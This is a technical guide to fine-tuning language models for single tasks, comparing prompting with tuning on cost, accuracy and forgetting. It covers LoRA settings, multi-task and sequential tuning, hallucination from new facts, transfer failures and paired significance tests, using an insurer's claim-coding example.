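The most common reason Jev fell short, in about 18 of 34 cases, was that the annotators followed a convention that was not clear from the label's name. One dataset of hateful posts has a label called "Incitement to Violence", which its annotators also used for posts promoting hate groups. Jev took the name literally and applied the label to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. The count of cases is approximate because a language model drafted the explanations for them and one of the researchers checked them.

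The next experiment gave Jev and other models 500 labelled training examples, plus a few hundred more for choosing between versions. For each method, Šuppa and Kopčan measured how much of the gap between the bare prompt and the published method it closed. On a test about whether posts support or oppose a claim, for example, the bare prompt scored 60.7, the published method 81.2 and Jev with improved questions 77.0, so the improved questions closed about 80 per cent of the gap. These are the medians over 13 tests:

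| Method | Cost to build | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev with adjusted probabilities | $0.04 | 23 |
| Jev with adjusted probabilities and improved questions | $1.66 | 72 |
| Fine-tuned encoder, a small model that outputs only labels | 0.37 GPU-hours | 59 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.8 27B | 1.03 GPU-hours | 97 |

A program found the improved questions by having a language model rewrite them and testing each version on the labelled examples, so labels are valuable even to someone who never trains a model. Fine-tuning a general model on the same labels still did best, and at $2 per GPU-hour it cost about the same as building the improved questions. Collecting 900 to 1,500 labels is likely to cost far more than either.

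Conventions were harder to convey in words than the insurer example suggests. Adding sentences that stated the conventions to the original prompts raised scores by 2.5 points, compared with 14.4 for the full set of improvements. Either few of the rules fit into a sentence, or the model also learns other things from the labels, such as how often each one occurs. None of these tests had more than about 40 possible labels, so 500 examples might help an insurer with 400 codes much less.

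*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) found that the best prompted systems came close on average to encoders fine-tuned on the same dataset they were tested on, though it could not establish that the two were equal. The prompted systems were clearly better than encoders fine-tuned on a different dataset. Prompting may therefore work better than fine-tuning for someone whose labelled data come from another company or country.

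*VRLLM* (2026) tested frontier models on a company's private transaction data. Without training, GPT-6 Astra did much better than earlier models, so general progress can carry over to data no public model has seen. But it gave only 266 different scores to 10,000 transactions, and OpenAI's decision model gave fewer than 50. If staff can check only 100 transactions and 200 share the top score, the scores don't show which of the 200 to check. The researchers concluded that scores fine enough for ranking still required supervised training.

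### Cost and speed

Developers often tune a small model because they expect it to be cheaper than a frontier model. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) reports savings of 46 to 76 per cent when a tuned 8-billion-parameter model evaluated 10,000 transcripts a day. Its GPU cost $134 a day, or 1.3 cents per transcript. The smallest saving, against GPT-4o, was $3,480 a month, which implies that GPT-4o cost about 2.5 cents per transcript. Because the GPU costs the same however much it is used, the tuned model would be cheaper than GPT-4o only above about 5,400 transcripts a day.

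GPT-4o is an old model to compare with. Šuppa and Kopčan paid a median of 5 cents per 1,000 items for Jev. Even if a transcript were 50 times as long as one of their items, Jev would cost about $25 a day for 10,000 transcripts, far less than the GPU. The tuned model's accuracy is also doubtful. On one of its questions, it scored 90.6 per cent by answering "pass" for all 53 test cases, 48 of which were passes.

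Speed is also a weaker reason to tune than it was, because decision models are faster than ordinary language models. In the emotion study, OpenAI's decision model was about five times faster than GPT-6 Luna, a general model from the same company. A small tuned model still has the advantage when the text must stay on the owner's computers. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) describes a tuned 3-billion-parameter model that runs on one consumer graphics card and finds relationships between characters and places in literary texts with an F1 of 0.83. Running a model locally avoids sending every document to another company, though logs and disks can still leak.

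### For which models the claim holds

Diao and colleagues' claim is nearly always right for base models, although a base model first needs some kind of SFT. If the model has only one narrow job, task examples can serve as that SFT. A model that must also handle other requests needs general examples too, since FLAN's ability to follow new kinds of instruction came from training on many different tasks.

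The claim also holds well for small instruction-tuned models if the labels come from the task itself. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters gained 20 to 30 points from such labels. Tuning on the wider field, or on another organisation's version of the task, was much less reliable and sometimes made the models worse. A team with no labels of its own should therefore be wary of downloading a "medical" or "legal" model, and test it against the general model it came from.

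Frontier models need task-specific tuning least, because their developers already train specialists in common domains such as mathematics and coding and combine them into one model. When a label's meaning matches its name, a prompt is often enough. General instruction tuning still falls short, even for frontier models, when there are hundreds of labels, when annotators follow unwritten rules, or when the scores must rank thousands of similar cases. But most comparisons in these cases have so far used short prompts. An insurer could give a frontier model the whole codebook and a few dozen past claims similar to the new one, chosen as Medprompt chose examples for exam questions, and might find that it needs no tuning.

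## Tuning a model for one task

An insurer that wants a model to assign codes to its claims should decide how to measure success before it trains anything. It should then try fixes that need no training, and tune the model only for the errors that remain.

### Build a test from real cases

The test should contain real requests, with answers that the people who do the work have agreed on. These cases should be newer than the training data. If the insurer splits its claims at random, claims from one storm will be in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well by recognising the storm. Training on claims up to June and testing on later ones avoids this. The insurer also needs a separate development set of a few hundred cases for comparing prompts and settings, so that the final test is used only at the end.

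In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal, S and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on questions and answers about a software library. GPT-4 judged about 82 per cent of the model's test answers correct. But each test question had a close match in the training set, with an average similarity of 0.89 on a scale where 1 means the same, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would handle new questions. Nearly half of the correct answers also contained details nobody had asked for.

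### Try prompting and retrieval

The prompt should include the full instructions, the codebook and a few similar past cases. Retrieval searches the organisation's documents for passages relevant to each request and adds them to the prompt. It suits facts that change, because updating a price list means replacing one document, while a tuned model would need retraining. However, retrieval makes prompts longer, and the search sometimes misses the right passage.

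### Sort the errors that remain

Reading about 100 wrong answers from the development set is usually enough to see what is going wrong. If the content is right but a program can't read it, the problem is format. If adding the missing fact to the prompt corrects the answer, the problem is knowledge. If the model has the facts and uses the right format but its answers still differ from the experts', the problem is judgement.

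Suppose the insurer's model gets 78 per cent of claims right. Of 100 errors, 15 have the correct code inside a sentence, which a stricter output format fixes. Another 25 become correct once the prompt contains the customer's policy terms, which better retrieval can supply. The remaining 60 stay wrong. They represent about 13 per cent of all claims, so training on them could raise accuracy by at most about 13 percentage points. The insurer can compare that gain with the price of tuning.

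### Choose a method for those errors

| Remaining error | What the team has | Method to try | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong format or wrong label | Past cases with correct answers | SFT | At least a few hundred checked labels |
| Right on some attempts, wrong on others | A verifier | RAFT | Sampling several answers per prompt |
| Poor judgement in open-ended answers | Experts who can compare two answers but not write their own | DPO | The experts' time |
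| Little knowledge of a whole field | A large body of text | Continued pretraining, then SFT | The most computing, and a new round of instruction tuning |

Supervised fine-tuning is the right method for the insurer's 60 errors, because its past claims already have codes to train on. If the insurer also wanted the model to write letters to customers, its senior staff might not have time to write a thousand examples, but they could pick the better draft from each of many pairs, which is enough for direct preference optimisation. Reward-ranked fine-tuning would suit a model that writes database queries, since a program can run each query and check the result.

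Continued pretraining, like ordinary pretraining, trains the model to predict the next token of raw documents. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that continued pretraining and retrieval are both better than SFT for adding knowledge, because a model needs to see a fact many times to learn it reliably and SFT datasets are small. Retrieval is the better choice for most single tasks. Continued pretraining makes sense when the model needs background from thousands of documents at once, as it might for a rare language or an unusual branch of engineering.

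### Start from a base or an instruction-tuned model

A team with only a few thousand examples is usually better off starting from an instruction-tuned model than from a base model. Becker and colleagues ran SFT on the Qwen3 4B base model with 3,468 general examples, and it scored 57.5 per cent on IFEval, while Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 86.0. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two models differ in far more than the number of examples, but a small team is unlikely to recreate what the developer's post-training added.

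RAFT also needs a model that already succeeds at the task sometimes, which favours starting from the instruction-tuned version. A base model is a reasonable choice when the team plans continued pretraining, or has many examples of one narrow output and no other use for the model.

### LoRA

Most teams don't need to update all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix *W* and trains a small correction to it:

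$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

When *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, then *B* has 4,096 rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns. The rank *r* determines how many weights the correction has, and α scales the correction. The full matrix has 16.8 million weights. With *r* = 16, *A* and *B* together have 131,072, less than 1 per cent of that number. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

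According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many accelerators as running the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more. The matrices LoRA trains, called an adapter, make a small file, and one server can hold many adapters and use a different one for each request. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the results, also called *LoRA Without Regret*, puts LoRA's computing at about 67 per cent of full fine-tuning's. The saving is therefore much larger in memory than in computing time.

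Researchers have disagreed about how much performance a model loses when it is trained with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found that LoRA at the usual low ranks did substantially worse on programming and mathematics, although it preserved more of the model's other abilities. Thinking Machines Lab later found no difference on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as LoRA was applied to all the layers and not just attention (the part that moves information between tokens). LoRA did worse when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity, so it is poorly suited to continued pretraining.

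O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) give the most useful settings in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. At Baseten, a company that tunes models for customers, they trained nine models on 5,000 examples from each of four customers' tasks. Full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA on validation loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98 per cent of the improvement. They recommend a LoRA rank of 64 with α = 32 and a learning rate of 10⁻³ that falls gradually over one pass through the data. That rate worked for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but tripling it often made training unstable, mostly in the larger models.

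The best learning rate for full fine-tuning was 3 × 10⁻⁵, about 33 times lower than for LoRA, although Thinking Machines Lab found a ratio of ten. Someone who uses a full fine-tuning rate in a LoRA run will probably conclude that LoRA doesn't work. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that proposed improvements to LoRA perform about as well as the original once each has a suitable learning rate.

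O'Neill and colleagues' data were unusually clean, because a model had revised every training answer until it passed the customer's evaluation. For a team with messier data, these settings are a starting point. Validation loss was a fair guide to quality when only settings such as the learning rate changed, but not across different model families, so a team comparing families needs its own test.

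### Hosted tuning services

A team can tune an open model on rented GPUs, or pay a provider to tune one of the provider's own models. The second option has become riskier. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page sets out how the company is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service:

| Date | Who can no longer start a tuning job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never tuned a model there |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days |
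| 6 January 2027 | Everyone else |

A company starting its first project in December 2026 therefore can't use the service. Existing customers can keep running their tuned models until OpenAI retires the base model. The tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, for example, had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026. OpenAI also scheduled its platform for storing and running evaluations to close on 30 November.

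With an open model, the team keeps the weights and decides when to replace them. Whether or not it chooses an open model, the team should store its test cases and training examples in its own files so that it can reuse them when it tunes the next model.

### One model for each task, or one for all

A company often has several tasks and must decide whether to tune a model for each. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) tested the options for customer support at Dialpad, a business telephone company. They trained more than 200 versions of 13 instruction-tuned models, which had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

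Four of the tasks came from public datasets: classifying what a customer wants, answering questions from help articles, summarising dialogues, and deciding how a chatbot should respond when it can call tools. The other four used Dialpad's call transcripts: listing follow-up actions, summarising meetings, and classifying the purpose and the outcome of calls. For classification, the score is the percentage of exact matches. For written answers, it is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer.

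These are averages over the four tasks in each group, with all weights trained (full) or with LoRA:

| Model and tasks | Untuned | One model per task, full | One model per task, LoRA | One model for all four, full | One model for all four, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, public | 51.6 | 58.6 | 58.7 | 58.1 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, Dialpad | 44.7 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 67.5 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, Dialpad | 48.9 | 67.6 | 68.6 | 69.6 | 69.8 |
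| Qwen3 1.7B, Dialpad | 31.8 | 64.5 | 54.2 | 58.0 | 53.5 |

Tuning helped far more on Dialpad's private tasks than on the public ones. When Qwen3 8B was tuned only to classify call outcomes into the company's own 30 categories, its accuracy rose from 37.5 to 84.1 per cent. Tuning one model on all four tasks worked almost as well as tuning a separate model for each. The gap on Dialpad's tasks was at most 2.5 points for 12 of the 13 models. The exception was Qwen3 1.7B, which scored 54.6 per cent on call outcomes when tuned on all four tasks and 76.2 per cent when tuned on that task alone. Formatting did not cause the drop, since about 96 per cent of the jointly tuned model's answers were valid labels.

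ROUGE-1 probably exaggerates the gains on written answers, because a tuned model learns the wording of the reference answers. Gemini 3 Flash also rated Qwen3 8B's written answers from 1 to 5. Tuning a separate model for each task raised the average rating from 3.51 to 4.38 on Dialpad's tasks, but only from 3.92 to 4.11 on the public ones.

A model tuned for one task can do very badly on others. Qwen3 8B scored 42.3 on chatbot responses after being tuned for them. The same tuning lowered its score from 49.0 to 18.1 on question answering and from 38.2 to 14.4 on dialogue summaries. A system that uses several such models therefore needs a reliable way to send each request to the right one.

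Teaching one model the tasks in sequence was worse still. Laskar and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on the public tasks in the order of the columns below, then tested the final model on all four:

| Qwen3 8B | Customer intent | Questions | Summaries | Chatbot responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 89.7 | 49.0 | 38.2 | 29.4 | 51.6 |
| One model per task, full | 99.5 | 39.6 | 53.0 | 42.3 | 58.6 |
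| One model for all four, full | 97.7 | 39.8 | 52.6 | 42.1 | 58.1 |
| In sequence, full | 25.9 | 21.0 | 48.4 | 42.4 | 34.4 |
| In sequence, LoRA | 78.6 | 30.9 | 47.4 | 39.6 | 49.1 |

Full fine-tuning on one task after another cut accuracy on customer intent from 99.5 to 25.9 per cent, far below the untuned model's 89.7. Some of the drop may come from lost formatting, since the task requires exact labels in a structured reply. When the researchers reversed the order, accuracy on intent, now the last task, was 98.9 per cent, but the score for chatbot responses, now the first, fell to 27.4.

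LoRA caused much less forgetting, but after four rounds of tuning the model's average was still slightly below the untuned model's. Sequential LoRA did better on Dialpad's tasks, where Qwen3.5 9B averaged 64.6, compared with 48.9 untuned and 69.6 with joint training.

LoRA may forget less partly because it learns less. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), the small language model BERT forgot 19.9 per cent with full fine-tuning and 0.6 per cent with LoRA, but its final accuracy was 64.5 per cent with full fine-tuning and 59.5 per cent with LoRA. Learning less can't be the whole explanation, because *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA often forgets less even when both methods learn the new task equally well.

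The safest way to add a task is to keep all the earlier training data and retrain on everything together, but this takes more computing every time. Training a separate adapter for the new task, starting from the original model, doesn't affect the other tasks but makes routing necessary again.

Laskar and colleagues also tried averaging a specialist's weights with those of the original model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = a\,\theta_{\text{tuned}} + (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{original}}$$

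For Qwen3 8B on Dialpad's tasks, merging with *a* = 0.5 raised the specialists' average score on tasks they weren't trained on by 10.9 points and lowered their score on their own tasks by 2.6 points. Merging needs no further training, but the smallest model lost 9.6 points on its own tasks.

Merging several specialists with one another is much less reliable. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged 25 random groups of eight specialists. In about two thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30 per cent of its score, and only one group kept every task within 10 per cent. The choice of tasks affected the results far more than the merging method did.

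### False statements after training on new facts

SFT on answers containing facts a model doesn't know can make the model worse at recalling facts it does know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues showed this with Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the model thousands of factual questions in many ways, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

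The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and its errors on other questions increased as it learned them. When the researchers trained it only on unknown facts and stopped at the best point, it still correctly answered 95.6 per cent of the test questions it had reliably known before. When they continued until it had memorised the whole training set, this fell to 55.8 per cent. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts prevents most of the damage, but either way the model learns few of the new facts.

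Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a way to teach a model new facts while preserving what it already knew. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known peaked at 93 per cent and then fell to 78. Accuracy stayed near 96 per cent when the training set had only known facts, so the new facts caused the loss.

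Their remedy, self-distillation, first trains the model for one pass on known facts and freezes a copy as the teacher. Leaving out a temperature setting, the loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

with the divergence averaged over the tokens of the training answers. The penalty discourages the model from changing its predictions more than the new facts require. Accuracy on old facts ended at 91 per cent, and the model learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary SFT. The extra cost is running the teacher on every training batch. LoRA was no substitute, since accuracy on old facts ended between 78 and 84 per cent at every rank they tried.

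If the training data are meant to teach a task and not new facts, Kaplan and colleagues suggest updating only the attention layers. This kept accuracy on old facts at 93 per cent, but the model learned just 1 per cent of the new ones. It may also reduce performance on the task, since Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA on attention alone did worse than LoRA on all the layers, even with small datasets.

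The damage also depends on which new facts the model learns. Training on invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made the model give wrong answers about real cities like Milan. When the names were random identifiers, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Training on an insurer's arbitrary claim codes may therefore do less harm than training on new facts about people and places, although the study didn't include such data.

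Becker and colleagues tackled the problem by rewriting the training answers. They broke each answer into separate claims, asked the base model about each one in several ways, and removed the claims it couldn't recall consistently. When the resulting model was asked for short biographies of 500 people, evidence supported 56 per cent of its claims, compared with 36 per cent after ordinary SFT. But it refused 252 of the requests, compared with 4 after ordinary SFT, and made only about half as many supported claims in total. The method suits tasks where a false statement does serious harm. A help desk that must answer obscure questions would do better with retrieval.

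### Poor results on data unlike the training set

For the help-article task, the customer support study trained models on simulated questions and tested them on questions written by experts. The two sets also differed in length, formatting and how they cited articles. Full fine-tuning on the 200 simulated examples lowered Qwen3 8B's ROUGE-1 score from 49.0 to 39.6, and LoRA lowered it to 45.8. Some of the drop may reflect wording alone, because ROUGE-1 measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. But a team that generates its training data with another model, as many do, risks the same result.

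Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied transfer in phishing detection. They used emails from the energy company Enron in the early 2000s, an old collection of spam and ordinary mail called SpamAssassin, and phishing emails from around 2020. They tuned each model once on Enron alone and once on all three. These are F1 scores out of 100:

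| Model | Enron, untuned | Enron, tuned on Enron | All three, untuned | All three, tuned on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.1 | 78.3 | 58.8 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.1 | 59.7 | 50.2 | 91.3 |
| Mistral 12B | 47.8 | 80.9 | 70.5 | 83.8 |

Training on all three collections improved Llama by 7.7 points on the broad test. Bobe and colleagues still conclude that Llama can't combine varied data. They compare its score of 78.3 with narrow training to its 66.5 with broad training, but those scores come from different tests. The results tables also don't show how the Enron-trained models did on the newer emails, which would be the most useful result for anyone worried about transfer.

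The labels are another problem. The researchers found obvious scams marked as legitimate, including a "Nigerian prince" letter. When they used the tuned Gemma model to look for more, its confident predictions differed from 18 per cent of all the labels. That is hard to reconcile with its 91 per cent accuracy on held-out emails, so a person would need to check the flagged cases.

The usual remedy for poor transfer is to train on examples from every source the model will be used on. The study gives some support for this, especially with Gemma, but collecting and labelling those examples may take more work than the rest of the project. A precaution that takes less work is to hold out one whole source, such as a region or a year, from training and measure how far the score falls on it.

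### Lost general and safety behaviour

Too many passes over the training data make a model worse at following other instructions. O'Neill and colleagues found that after about two passes, validation loss rose and instruction following declined, while judged quality on the task did not improve. Stopping after one or two passes therefore helps and has no drawback. Mixing general examples into the training set or merging the tuned model with the original also helps, but these methods lengthen training or slightly lower the task score.

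The evidence on safety is less direct, because it comes from general preference training. As earlier sections described, DPO on pairs of similar refusals made one model refuse far fewer unsafe requests, and DPO on Chatbot Arena votes lowered another's safety score. The researchers did not intend either result. A team should therefore test its model before and after tuning, using both unsafe requests and harmless ones that look unsafe. If the tuned model refuses fewer unsafe requests, the team can add examples of good refusals to the training data, but too many will make the model refuse legitimate requests.

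### Decide whether tuning worked

Suppose the prompted model gets 80 per cent of 400 test cases right and the tuned model gets 84. If each model had answered a different random sample of 400 cases, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times 0.20}{400}+\frac{0.84\times 0.16}{400}} = 0.027$$

The gain of 4 points is about 1.5 standard errors, short of the two that researchers usually ask for. Quadrupling the test set to 1,600 cases in each sample would halve the standard error, making the same gain about 2.9 standard errors, but this is expensive when experts have to label every case.

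Giving both models the same cases is a cheaper way to get a clearer answer. Some claims are easy and some are hard, and with separate samples one model may simply get more of the easy ones. With the same cases, that source of error disappears. The cases that both models get right or both get wrong also reveal nothing about which is better, so only the disagreements count. If the tuned model alone is right on *b* cases and the prompted model alone is right on *c*, the difference in standard errors is roughly

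$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A rise from 80 to 84 per cent of 400 cases means *b* − *c* = 16. Suppose the tuned model fixes 26 errors and introduces 10. Then *z* = 16/6, or about 2.7, and a result this uneven would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. If the two models' errors were unrelated, *b* would be about 67, *c* about 51, and *z* back at 1.5. Pairing helps because a tuned model usually makes many of the same mistakes as the model it came from. For scores that aren't simply right or wrong, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Becker and colleagues used, makes a similar case-by-case comparison.

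Small test sets are common even in careful work. Dialpad's test of identifying a call's purpose has 200 cases. Qwen3 8B scored 60.0 per cent on it when tuned for that task alone and 59.5 per cent when trained jointly on several tasks, a difference of one call.

The insurer in the example should also check the 10 new errors before release. If they are all large liability claims, it may prefer the old model despite its lower score. The test compares only these two models, and another tuning run with a different random seed could score a few points higher or lower. To find out whether the method works, and not just whether this model is better, the insurer would need to repeat the training several times.
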